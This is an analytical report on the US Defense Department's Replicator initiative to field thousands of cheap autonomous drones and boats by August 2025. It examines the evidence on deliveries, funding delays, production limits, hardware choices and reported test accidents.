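# Replicator's delivery record against its August 2025 goal, and what it showed

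## What did Replicator promise to deliver by August 2025?

Replicator was a US Defense Department initiative to give American forces several thousand cheap autonomous drones and boats by the end of August 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, coordinated the effort. Based on public evidence, it fell short. A former military official at DIU said in August 2025 that troops had received "hundreds" of systems by the time he left in June, with thousands more on contract. The exact count is classified.

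Kathleen Hicks and Aaron Sherman quote his remark in *Move Fast and Scale* (June 2026). They have a stake in how people read it, because Hicks launched Replicator as deputy secretary of defense and Sherman wrote her speeches. Their history is still probably the most detailed public account of what the initiative was for and how it worked. In September 2024 the Pentagon added a second effort, Replicator 2, to defend bases against small drones, and officials came to call the original Replicator 1. The August 2025 goal applies only to Replicator 1.

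### The goal and the reasoning behind it

Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 in a speech to a defense industry conference. Defence Connect's *US officials detail ‘Replicator’ plan for attritable autonomous systems* quotes her as saying the Pentagon aimed "to field attritable autonomous systems at scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains". She set a deadline of 18 to 24 months.

An autonomous system here is an uncrewed aircraft, boat or other vehicle that carries out some of its tasks without continuous human control. "Attritable" means cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it in use. In November 2023, Hicks said she had in mind tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars per unit, not millions, according to the Department of Defense transcript *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table*. That excluded the much larger uncrewed jets that the Air Force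 was developing. The goal required systems in more than one domain (air, land, space, and the sea, on or below the surface), and Hicks told the same reporters that she wouldn't force a program into every domain. The 18 months would have run out in February 2025, but officials came to treat the later end of the range, August, as the deadline.

Replicator was meant to counter China's advantage in the ships, missiles and people it could bring to a war in the western Pacific. Hicks proposed to do this with platforms that were "small, smart, cheap, and many", as the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* quotes her. The example was Ukraine, which was using as many as 10,000 low-cost systems a month against a larger Russian force, according to estimates cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

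The research service, which advises Congress, also explains why many cheap systems might be better than a few expensive ones. A force that spreads its combat power over thousands of drones loses little when one is destroyed, and the enemy has a harder time finding and destroying enough of them to weaken the force. Shooting down a drone can also cost more than the drone itself. If a drone costs $100,000 and the missile fired at it costs $1 million (round numbers, for illustration), the defender spends $900,000 more than the attacker loses, even when the missile hits.

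That last argument works only if the drone can reach the fight and fly in the weather there, since otherwise nobody needs to fire a missile at it. The Pacific is large and often stormy, and the Congressional Research Service lists range and weather as open questions about the systems the Pentagon chose. Officials said they wanted the cheap systems to supplement ships and aircraft, not replace them.

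### Three aims under one name

Hicks and Sherman write that they wanted the name "Replicator" to convey three aims. The first was to produce and deploy attritable autonomous systems in quantity. The second was to create a process that the Pentagon could repeat for whatever its leaders needed next. The third was to change the department's habits by showing people who had grown cynical about reform that a new weapon could move quickly from prototype to mass production.

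The record suggests that the two broader aims predate the drones' failure to arrive. On 6 September 2023, nine days after the launch, Hicks said in a second speech that the effort was "driving culture change just as much as technology change", according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). According to Hicks and Sherman, the aim of reform came even before the choice of drones. They recall that in June 2023 an adviser named Joy Shanaberger proposed that the Pentagon's leaders make one big near-term bet that would rally the whole department. Early drafts called it a "Trojan Horse". The group chose uncrewed systems for the bet only after that.

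But Hicks also said how to judge Replicator. When a reporter complained in November 2023 that he couldn't work out how to track it, she told him to watch whether the department would "field, within 18 to 24 months, thousands of attritable autonomous systems". If it did, and could explain how, she said, companies would learn to trust the Pentagon as a customer that moves within a two-year budget cycle. She thus presented the aims as connected, with the delivered drones as proof that the new process worked. The later argument over whether Replicator succeeded is largely about whether it could fail the first aim and still have achieved the other two.

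### How the Pentagon chose and bought the systems

Through Replicator, Hicks planned to take projects that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines already had under way and move them from working prototypes to production in volume. Defense officials call this kind of gap the "valley of death", where promising projects run out of money or never find a committed buyer. Replicator was not a conventional program with its own office and budget line.

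According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), officials first worked out with Indo-Pacific Command, the US military command for the Pacific, which missions it needed such systems for. The services then surveyed the systems they already had in development and nominated candidates. Finally, officials evaluated the candidates against a set of criteria to decide which to accelerate first. A steering group led by Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met every quarter to settle disputes. DIU's director, Doug Beck, ran a working group below it that met about once a month.

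In December 2023 Hicks approved the first tranche, later labeled Replicator 1.1, and sent some other nominated systems back for more development and analysis. She approved a second tranche, Replicator 1.2, in the summer of 2024. It added more air and sea systems, along with software for what the Pentagon calls collaborative autonomy, in which many drones, often from different makers, coordinate on a task. Everything in the second tranche had little more than a year after approval to reach the troops.

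DIU coordinated the effort, but the services bought the systems through their own acquisition offices. Hicks and Sherman give two reasons. Senate appropriators had made clear in July 2023 that they wanted the services in charge of their own purchases. Hicks and Sherman were also thinking of a task force that Defense Secretary Robert Gates had used to rush surveillance drones to Iraq and Afghanistan. They say it met the immediate need but left few lasting changes in how the services bought things.

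Replicator was supposed to save most of its time by cutting paperwork. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and the military department confirm the need for a capability in turn, each passing a memo to the next. Hicks and Sherman say that setting requirements and selecting systems usually takes one to two years. For Replicator, the officials concerned settled the matter together on a secure call. Meanwhile, other teams checked how many units a factory could produce, what each might cost and which existing contracts the services could use. The first tranche was approved about three months after the steering group's first meeting in late September 2023.

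### "Concurrency" and what testing is for

Concurrency, which means starting production before the design is finished, has a bad reputation in weapons buying. If a fault turns up late, the military already owns faulty machines and has to pay to fix them. Hicks anticipated the comparison in an August 2024 speech. She said Replicator was running approvals in parallel, not "building fighter jets before the design is done".

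That seems fair for some of the systems. The only weapon the Pentagon named from the first tranche in May 2024 was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, or drone that circles while its operator looks for a target and then destroys itself in the attack. Ukrainian forces had already used Switchblade drones in combat. But Defense Daily's *Replicator Picks Include Both Deployed Capabilities, Newer Systems, DIU Director Says* describes a mix that included systems not yet in operational use, and Hicks and Sherman acknowledge in a note that some nominated systems still needed hardware or software development. For those systems, a shorter schedule could leave less time for engineering as well as paperwork.

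Hicks and Sherman's favorite precedent is the mine-resistant trucks that Gates rushed to Iraq. Congress's auditors praised that program in 2009 for producing, testing and fielding vehicles at the same time. This was more or less concurrency, and it worked. But the auditors also noted that the program used only proven technologies, while Replicator's drones depended on newer ones, and most of all on software.

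Operational testing puts a drone in the hands of ordinary military users under realistic conditions to find out whether it works as intended. The manufacturer's trials and the engineering tests that come before it can show that the drone meets its specification, such as flying a certain distance with a certain load. Operational testing can show whether a crew with a few weeks of training can launch it in the rain, whether the radio link survives jamming, and whether the unit can repair it with the tools it carries. The results also affect how many usable drones a given total represents. If one in five fails on launch, a unit with 1,000 drones can expect about 800 to work.

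Testers normally try to settle such things before a weapon goes out to units in large numbers, because fixing a design costs far less than fixing weapons already built. One can argue for relaxing this with attritable systems, since they cost little, carry no crew, and can often be corrected through software updates. Hicks made a similar point about software in November 2023, when a reporter told her what he had heard from a company that makes autonomous boats. The company had said that 500 vessels could follow one another in formation tomorrow, but that the complex cooperation everyone was hoping for was a long way off. Hicks replied that software improves much faster than a traditional weapons platform, and that experiments and exercises would carry the systems to fielding within the 24 months. The public goal never specified which of those two levels of autonomy the thousands of systems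 had to reach.

### The money

Replicator's planned budget was about $1 billion over two years. Hicks first gave that figure publicly in March 2024, split evenly between fiscal years 2024 and 2025 (Robertson, 2024, *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*). She later described the initiative as only 0.059 percent of the Defense Department's budget.

$1 billion would buy 2,000 systems at $500,000 each or 5,000 at $200,000, so it could cover "multiple thousands" at prices within the range Hicks had described. This rough estimate could be too high, because some of the money went to software, or too low, because Hicks required whoever nominated hardware for the second tranche to find the money for it elsewhere. The plan also assumed that Congress would pass its budgets more or less on time, which it did not.

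### Why the goal was hard to score

The Pentagon decided early to disclose Replicator's intent and target date but keep most other details secret. Hicks and Sherman explain that they wanted Beijing to know something was coming without learning what it was, and that they worried China and Russia would steal the designs. When reporters asked in November 2023 when she would announce the chosen systems, Hicks replied that officials would select them but might not announce them.

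The budget was partly secret too. The 2024 spending law acknowledged "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator, and Hicks and Sherman write that Congress and the department agreed to publish a figure below the real total. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024) put the year's funding at about $500 million. The same release identified the Switchblade 600 and some broad categories, such as uncrewed boats and counter-drone systems, but other choices stayed classified. The five-month gap between approval and announcement arose partly because DIU, an office built to work with commercial firms, had no legal authority to classify anything, so another Pentagon office had to write the secrecy rules.

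Members of Congress could learn more in private. Hicks counted nearly 40 briefings on Capitol Hill between October 2023 and August 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD puzzling out capability focus area for Replicator 2.0* (2024). At a public U.S. House subcommittee hearing on the initiative in October 2023, the chairman, Mike Gallagher, opened by asking what Replicator was and whether it could work.

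There was therefore no public target number. "Multiple thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000. A more exact figure presumably exists, since the Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?* (September 2025) refers to DIU's reports that it was on track to deliver "the planned quantity". There was also no public list of which systems would count. Hicks had said that healthy drone programs would continue unchanged outside Replicator, so a drone bought in those two years might not count toward the total.

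Hundreds of systems can't satisfy any reading of "multiple thousands", so the missing number matters less than the verb. A system can be on contract (ordered from its maker), delivered (handed to a military unit) or fielded (in a trained unit's hands and ready for use), and the count shrinks at each stage. The Pentagon never published a definition of "fielded", and its officials used other verbs too. Hicks promised in 2023 to "field" the systems, but in her speech of 7 August 2024 the goal was "enabling" multiple thousands. The accompanying fact sheet, the Department of Defense's *Structuring Change to Last* (2024), said Replicator was on track to "deliver" them. That November, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) used "fielding" again. This may just be loose drafting, but thousands of systems on contract could count as "enabling" thousands without any of them being fielded.

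Even after delivery, the services have to change their doctrine, training and organization before new systems reach full operational capability, according to the Belfer Center study. The DOD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) examined whether the first tranche suited its main customer. It came out on 2 September 2025, days after the deadline, and is classified, with no redacted public version.

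## How many systems had arrived by the deadline, and which ones?

The Pentagon has never published a delivery count for Replicator 1. Its officials described progress without giving figures, and a few have said a little more since leaving. The best figure is still the former DIU official's "hundreds", which covers deliveries up to June 2025, about two months before the deadline.

### What officials said, and when

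The first deliveries came in May 2024. According to Hicks and Sherman, Hicks told Pentagon reporters about them at a round table a few weeks after the department had named the Switchblade 600. They give no quantity.

By August 2024 the Pentagon had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts, as Albon reported in *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (2024), and the first units had trained on their new systems. The 30 efforts are different products, so we can't tell from that number how many machines the Pentagon ordered. One contract might cover a few prototypes and another a thousand drones. Doug Beck declined to say even how many kinds of platform DIU was buying. Hicks said the department was on track to reach multiple thousands of systems by the end of August 2025.

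She repeated that on 10 January 2025, in her last major speech before leaving office. *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reports that senior Pentagon officials also said the program was on schedule, but that many of the people working on it outside the Pentagon said it needed more money and more weapons on order.

Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, told Congress in written testimony on 18 June 2025 that Replicator 1 had "made enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands of unmanned systems", as quoted by Hicks and Sherman. That wording could describe 300 deliveries or 3,000. He added that the next budget would pay for "thousands more", which suggests that he was already counting some thousands, though he may have been counting orders rather than deliveries.

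At the deadline, the Pentagon declined to say how many systems had arrived. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*, a defense official wrote that the administration was ensuring the "successful transition of proven Replicator capabilities" to the services, but would add nothing about status or cost. Several other spokespeople offered no update after repeated requests. At an industry conference around the same time, Sarah Pearson, a DIU director, called Replicator a "prototype effort", although it was meant to move past prototypes into mass production.

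According to the Belfer Center study, DIU reported being on track "as of August 2025". The phrase could give the date of DIU's report or the target date for delivery. Either way, DIU was reporting that it still expected to deliver the systems, not that it had delivered them.

### Where "hundreds" comes from

The former official is T.S. Allen, an Army officer who had directed Replicator 1, and he gave the figure at a public event on 21 August 2025. According to the transcript, the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), his team had delivered hundreds of drones to troops in the joint force by the time he left, not just to "some exercise in Indiana". He said the thousands more on contract were "still rolling off the assembly line". He said he had left a couple of months earlier, and the June date comes from Hicks and Sherman.

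Allen's figure therefore leaves out the last two or three months before the deadline. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900. He also said "drones", which might not include boats. But he had little reason to understate the number, since he had run the program and considered the result a success. If deliveries had passed a thousand by June, he would presumably have said so, unless the secrecy rules prevented it.

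Other publications repeat the figure, mostly relying on Allen. The Congressional Research Service attributes it to "one former defense official" and links to the Brookings event, but changes his claim slightly. Allen said "deliver", while the research service wrote that the department had "fielded" only hundreds, and it moved the date from his departure to the summer of 2025. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* then cited the research service for the claim that only hundreds had materialized by the target date, without mentioning that the claim rested on one person. Readers who see the number in all three places could easily mistake it for three separate findings.

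The source of the count in The Washington Times (2025) is harder to identify. Its 13 November article says that the initiative "seems to have fielded only hundreds" and names only the Congressional Research Service as a source for the count. The count may have come from one of the dozen people the paper interviewed, who included current and former defense officials and industry leaders who had worked directly with Replicator. Some executives with Replicator contracts told the paper that they had never learned the target figure.

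According to *US military faces difficulties deploying AI-based weapons*, a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the Wall Street Journal reported on 26 September 2025 that the military had missed its goal, citing unnamed people familiar with the program. This is evidence of a shortfall that doesn't depend on Allen. The Journal article probably didn't give a number, because Responsible Statecraft used it for the technical problems but took the count from the Congressional Research Service.

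The best sign of a second source for "hundreds" is that DefenseScoop attributed the figure to "several current and former defense officials". Allen had already left, so he can't be one of the current ones. But he is the only person DefenseScoop quotes giving the number. This is fairly good evidence that deliveries were in the hundreds in June 2025, and weaker evidence about the end of August.

### The systems the Pentagon bought

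The Congressional Research Service lists four models that officials have confirmed by name, but gives no quantity or contract value for any of them. A fifth, the Dive-LD, appears only in press reports. Officials have also confirmed that they chose drone boats, but have not said which ones.

| System | Maker | What it is | Known recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | Loitering munition | Army |
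| Altius-600 | Anduril | Small drone, bought as a loitering munition | Marine Corps |
| Ghost-X | Anduril | Small reconnaissance drone | Army |
| C-100 | Performance Drone Works | Reconnaissance quadcopter | Army |
| Dive-LD (reported only) | Anduril | Uncrewed undersea vehicle | Not public |
| Drone boats | Not officially named | Uncrewed surface vessels | Navy |

The Switchblade 600 has the fullest public record. Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-in-command, cited it to the Brookings audience as an example of a weapon already in the pipeline and ready to scale. She said that, if she remembered correctly, output had been "in the single digits", but she didn't say whether that was per week or per month. The plan was to build many more while reports were still coming back from Ukraine, and to adjust the design during production.

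At least some of them reached the Pacific. A photograph that DefenseScoop published shows a soldier of the 25th Infantry Division firing a Switchblade 600 during new-equipment training in Hawaii. The caption links the weapon to an Army "directed requirement", which lets the Army buy urgently needed equipment without waiting for the normal process. Hicks had mentioned such requirements among the existing work that Replicator built on, so this may well have been a Replicator purchase, but the caption isn't enough to confirm it.

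Responsible Statecraft cites an estimate of well over $100,000 for each Switchblade 600, compared with as little as $300 for some Ukrainian drones. The comparison is rough, since a $300 drone carries a much smaller warhead over a much shorter distance. Still, $100,000 is near the bottom of the price range Hicks described in 2023, so the Switchblade met the Pentagon's standard for "attritable", though not Ukraine's.

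Less is public about the other aircraft. Allen said that Replicator had bought Altius-600 loitering munitions for the Marines and called this "huge", but gave no number. The Ghost-X and C-100 are for finding targets rather than hitting them. The Washington Times places both in the second tranche, with contracts in November 2024.

Allen said Replicator had worked with the Navy to invite bids for drone boats and for the software to coordinate them. DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025), a trade-press account based on the Journal's reporting, names BlackSea as the maker of one of the boats. Allen expected that by the late 2020s the Navy would probably have the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels, and he thought this would prove to be the initiative's most important effect. His forecast does not show how many boats the Navy had in August 2025.

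Two other systems appear in lists of what Replicator supported, and neither adds much to the count. Allen said the initiative had accelerated the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, which is meant to lead to cheaper long-range strike weapons, but he described it as more of a development effort. The Congressional Research Service also lists Fortem Technologies' DroneHunter F700. Its entry links to the announcement of the first Replicator 2 purchase, in January 2026, so the DroneHunter presumably doesn't belong in Replicator 1's total.

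### One brigade's drones

The most concrete account of the systems in use is a story Allen told at Brookings. In about May 2025, the commander of an Army brigade (a few thousand soldiers) visited the Replicator office. When he took command a year earlier, his brigade had no modern drones. The Army had only a couple of what Allen called "ancient" surveillance aircraft.

The brigade received Switchblade 600s, Ghost-Xs and C-100s through Replicator, giving it some drones to find targets and others to attack them. The commander had found the drones to be among his most lethal weapons in recent exercises. His staff then spent about an hour going through what still needed fixing, and Allen said the list was "pretty long".

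This is better evidence of fielding than any of the official statements, because it describes soldiers who had the systems, had practiced with them and knew their faults. Replicator was also quick, at least for this brigade, which had its Ghost-Xs and C-100s within about six months of the contracts that The Washington Times dates to November 2024. Robertson notes that the Pentagon often takes more than ten years to get equipment to troops after signing a contract.

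That was only one brigade, though, and Allen said only that it got "a bunch" of each system. The commander had recently shown the drones to Hegseth in Poland, so some of what Replicator delivered was in Europe rather than the Pacific. Allen thought land forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

### How far short was it?

Kumar mentioned $150,000 to $200,000 as a typical price for a drone at the time, while the Pentagon was aiming for $10,000 to $50,000 with a copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone. As an illustration, Replicator's $1 billion would have bought about 5,000 to 6,700 drones at Kumar's price if the Pentagon had spent it on nothing else.

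If half the money had gone to boats and software (an invented share, since the real one isn't public), the rest would still have bought 2,500 to 3,300 drones. This fits Allen's statement that thousands were on contract.

The lowest total that could count as "multiple thousands" is 2,000 systems. The first deliveries came in late May 2024, about 15 months before the end of August 2025, so the makers needed to deliver an average of about 133 systems a month to reach that total.

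Allen's "hundreds" covers roughly the first 13 of those months. The average was about 23 a month if he meant 300, or about 69 if he meant 900, which is half of what was needed. To reach 2,000 in the remaining two and a half months, the makers would have had to deliver 440 a month if they had started from 900, more than six times their earlier average. If they had started from 300, they would have needed 680 a month, about 30 times the earlier average.

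An average is somewhat misleading for a program like this, since factories start slowly and speed up. Deliveries in the spring of 2025 were probably well above those of the previous summer. Hicks's schedule may have put most of the deliveries near the end, in which case she could have been right in January that the program was on track even though few systems had arrived. Or she may have been counting orders rather than deliveries.

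But even the smaller of the two jumps would have been a remarkable success, and the Pentagon reported no such thing when DefenseScoop asked. Its silence is only weak evidence, because it had been secretive about the numbers all along. Together with what the Journal's sources said, though, it makes a last-minute jump look unlikely.

### The count since August 2025

In November 2025 the Pentagon confirmed that the entire Replicator portfolio had moved from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. The Washington Times (2025) reported this on 18 November but gave no delivery figure.

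The next month, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, told a defense forum in California that the initiative was "alive," according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025). His forces were running simulations of how they would use the systems and holding live exercises in secure places outside the western Pacific. So he had some working equipment, but he gave no count, and a useful exercise might need only a few dozen drones.

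At the same forum, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the group's work with Paparo was on larger drones, including one-way attack drones. This makes any later total harder to interpret. If DAWG buys different machines from the ones Hicks approved in 2023 and 2024, it isn't obvious who would decide whether they count toward her goal. A May 2026 opinion article in Defense One, *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, describes Replicator as officially dissolved, whereas the Pentagon had spoken of a transition.

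Hicks and Sherman wrote in June 2026 that they could not say for sure whether industry had delivered enough systems by the end of August 2025, but that the goal "may have indeed been met" in the months since. They had left government in January 2025 and were relying on public information, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. If deliveries stood at 900 in June 2025 and continued at 69 a month, they would have reached 2,000 in about October 2026, or sooner if production was rising. If deliveries stood at 300 and continued at 23 a month, they would not have reached 2,000 until 2031.

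In November 2026, the Pentagon announced a much larger number. It said a different office, which manages its uncrewed systems, had delivered more than 25,000 systems that year to Central Command, the US military command for the Middle East. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 uncrewed boats and undersea vehicles, at a total cost of about $782 million.

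The Pentagon did not present these systems as Replicator deliveries, and they can't fill the gap in the record. They went to another command, in some cases more than a year after the deadline, and about 19 in 20 were for defense against drones. The attack drones come closest to what Hicks had in mind. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) illustrates the announcement with a model called LUCAS, which appears to be the Shahed copy Kumar mentioned at Brookings. She said her office had started work on it, but she didn't describe it as part of Replicator.

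## Why did deliveries fall behind, and what technical problems were reported?

The Pentagon has never publicly explained the shortfall. Hicks and Sherman write that if industry missed the target, "we cannot say why". Public evidence points to four possible causes: late funding, slow production, badly chosen hardware and software that wasn't ready. The first two could directly explain why so few systems had arrived. The hardware and software problems had more to do with whether the systems were useful once delivered, although fixing them also took time and money.

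If Allen is right that thousands of systems were on contract by June 2025, the Pentagon had ordered enough of them. The delay would then have come from late orders, slow production, or quite possibly both.

### Late money

Hicks's team planned to take the first half of Replicator's $1 billion from existing budget lines or other programs, and to request the second half in the budget for fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024. When Congress hasn't passed a budget by October, the Pentagon runs on a stopgap law called a continuing resolution, which largely freezes each budget line at the previous year's amount. That was a problem for Replicator, which depended on moving money into things the services had not been buying in volume.

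Congress passed the 2024 defense budget in March 2024, six months late and about three months after Hicks had approved the first tranche. In the meantime, the Pentagon asked to redirect unspent money from 2023, an amount Responsible Statecraft puts at $300 million. Four committees would normally have reviewed the request, but according to Hicks and Sherman, Senate appropriators shortened the process by cancelling the slow-spending budget lines that the Pentagon had identified and putting the money into the 2024 budget for Replicator.

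Congress also gave DIU its own $983 million that year, some of which went to autonomous systems. In April 2025, Senator Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote that Replicator had spent $500 million. The first year's money therefore seems to have arrived late but more or less in full.

The second year went worse. The Pentagon had written Replicator into its 2025 request, but Congress passed no regular defense budget, so the department ran on a stopgap for the full year for the first time. The gap lasted until 4 July 2025, when a separate spending law provided $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, partly for "preventing delays in delivery". Hicks and Sherman say this made up for the missing money. But it came eight weeks before the deadline, too late for most factories to turn it into deliveries.

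Late funding is therefore a good explanation for delays in any purchases that were waiting on the 2025 budget. It may have especially affected the second tranche, because whoever nominated its hardware had to pay for it from frozen budgets. It is a weaker explanation for delays in the first tranche, which was funded 17 months before the deadline.

Kumar also played down money as a constraint, saying at the Brookings Institution event in August 2025 that the team had not thought it needed a larger total budget. She praised Congress for providing funds that could move from research to production without a new approval, but in these remarks she did not address when the money arrived.

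### Slow production

In September 2025, Shelby Holliday, Heather Somerville and Brenna Smith reported in The Wall Street Journal that some systems were too expensive, or too slow to make, for the Pentagon to buy as many as it needed. They did not name the systems.

The best-documented stoppage was at AeroVironment, the Switchblade's maker. In an earnings call on 4 March 2025, AeroVironment (2025) told investors that high winds and fires around Los Angeles had caused long shutdowns and power cuts. The fires disrupted its manufacturing and supplies but did not damage its buildings. The company also reported occasional trouble with suppliers as it increased production of loitering munitions. Hicks and Sherman mention the stoppages in a note, without claiming that they explain the shortfall, and point out that AeroVironment was only one of several makers.

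The weather probably explains little of the delay, because AeroVironment's revenue from loitering munitions rose 46 percent that quarter from a year earlier, to $83.9 million, and the company said Switchblade production was still on track.

The more serious limit may have been how many Switchblades AeroVironment could make, even in a good quarter. The Switchblade 600 brought in just over 70 percent of that revenue, or about $59 million. The Journal put the weapon's price at around $100,000. AeroVironment's figures for Ukraine suggest about $170,000, since it said that $40 million worth of the weapons had destroyed nearly $3 billion of enemy equipment, or $13 million for each one launched. At those prices, $59 million would pay for 350 to 590 weapons for all customers over three months. The real number was probably lower, because some of the revenue would have come from other equipment and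 services. A much larger factory in Utah was not due to open until around the end of 2025.

By contrast, BlackSea Technologies was building dozens of its small drone boats a month by August 2025, according to procurement records cited in Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). Kumar likewise told the Brookings Institution audience that Replicator's quantities, though ambitious, hadn't really tested the supply chains. She expected serious shortages if the Pentagon tried to buy hundreds of thousands of systems.

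Kumar also said that some of the slowness was a choice. The team gave contracts to new firms that it knew might not make hundreds or thousands of units in two years, because it wanted them to build up their factories for later. She acknowledged that this was risky after Hicks had publicly promised thousands. Slow production is probably still the best explanation for the gap between orders and deliveries, but it seems to have affected some products much more than others.

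### Hardware chosen in a hurry

According to the Journal, Replicator acquired about a dozen kinds of autonomous system, three of which were unfinished or existed only as a concept when officials selected them. Some people involved blamed the services for pushing systems that weren't ready. Others said DIU had not rigorously tested hardware and software before buying them and had instructions to buy drones with older technology.

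The complaints that the systems were too new and that they were too old could both be true of a mixed set of purchases. The Journal's sources also said that uniformed officers without technical expertise had a lot of influence over which drones the Pentagon would buy in large numbers, and that some models needed extensive work before they could operate autonomously.

The Switchblade 600 shows how the deadline could lead to a worse purchase. It was among Replicator's largest purchases, according to Mezha's *The US Army has faced difficulties in deploying unmanned systems*, a Ukrainian summary of the Journal's article. The Journal reported that the weapon had struggled in Ukraine, and that an Army intelligence center's analysis suggested it would be vulnerable to communications jamming. AeroVironment replied that it had since improved the weapon a great deal. But the Journal's sources said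 the Army declined to buy the newer models for Replicator because switching would have caused delays.

If this is right, the Army accepted a known weakness to save time. It is also hard to reconcile with Kumar's account that the design would keep changing during production.

The Journal was most critical of the purchase of hundreds of BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) boats. Its sources said the boats weren't designed for long, complex missions in the Pacific, and that Navy officers had pushed for them without clearly understanding their limits. The military then repeatedly changed the software, which raised costs and caused further setbacks. The Navy did not respond to the Journal's questions.

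Reuters reported that the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea. It also reported that the autonomous boats the United States wants can cost as much as a few million dollars each, compared with about $250,000 for Ukraine's mostly remote-controlled ones. A boat at the top of that range would be too expensive to count as attritable by the standard Hicks gave in 2023. In a July 2025 meeting, Deputy Defense Secretary Steven Feinberg questioned whether some of the Navy's drone boats were cost-effective, according to three people briefed on the meeting.

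### What went wrong in tests

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off the California coast. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit it from the side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and identified the boats' makers as BlackSea and a rival, Saronic. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

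A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and the outside software steering them. DIU then indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety. The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment on the accidents.

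The Journal's September article described more problems in California, at an event the Pentagon held in August 2025 to show off what Replicator had acquired. The rudder on a BlackSea boat failed, and the boat drifted away. Anduril had to delay launching an aerial drone because of a possible fault in the launch tubes. Software on several boats misidentified objects or failed to identify them. Some participants nevertheless told the Journal that the exercise had been a success.

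Anduril later gave its own account of what appears to be the same launch problem. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said routine checks at a separate site found a software fault that made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously. It paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone two days later.

Two more reports about Anduril followed in November 2025. The Journal described a May 2025 exercise in which the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their instructions and stopped in the water, and crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that excerpts the article, quotes four sailors who warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless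 someone corrected the software immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats stopped, so some of the 30 may have kept working.

The other report, Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, reported that two Altius drones had crashed that month during Air Force tests in Florida, one of them after falling 8,000 feet. A Ghost-X had spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany in early 2025. Anduril said the Ghost-X had a rotor problem, which it fixed. An Army spokesman said the model had performed strongly in several climates but needed better power management in extreme cold.

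All of these accidents happened in tests, demonstrations or exercises. Their connection to Replicator varies.

| Incident | Setting | Connection to Replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost-X crash, early 2025 | Army exercise | Replicator bought this model, but perhaps not this aircraft |
| Idle boats with Anduril software, May 2025 | Navy exercise | Not public |
| Capsized support boat, mid-2025 | Navy test | Replicator bought this model of BlackSea boat |
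| Collision, July 2025 | Navy test | Same BlackSea model; DIU had acquired technology for the test |
| Rudder, launch and recognition faults, August 2025 | Demonstration | Direct, since the event was for Replicator's systems |
| Two Altius crashes, November 2025 | Air Force tests | Replicator bought Altius-600s for the Marines, but these tests came after the deadline |

The reports of trouble in combat come from Ukraine and mostly involve jamming. Besides the Switchblade's problems, Reuters reported that Russian jamming had defeated an early version of Anduril's Ghost drone. Replicator bought its successor, the Ghost-X, which Anduril says fixed the problem.

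### Software for many drones from many makers

A person can fly one drone with a controller and a radio link, but collaborative autonomy required Replicator's drones to find a target together, choose which of them would attack it, and keep working if jamming cut them off from their operators.

This is hard partly because each maker's drone has its own controls and its own way of reporting where it is and what it sees. The software connecting them has to translate all of this into one shared picture. Otherwise two drones may attack the same truck while another truck drives away. The software also has to reassign tasks whenever a drone crashes or loses contact, perhaps while the remaining drones have different and outdated information.

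Larger groups make all of this harder. Ten drones form 45 pairs that could collide or duplicate each other's work, 30 drones form 435, and 100 form 4,950. Good software doesn't have to manage every pair separately, but a method that works for ten drones can still fail for 100.

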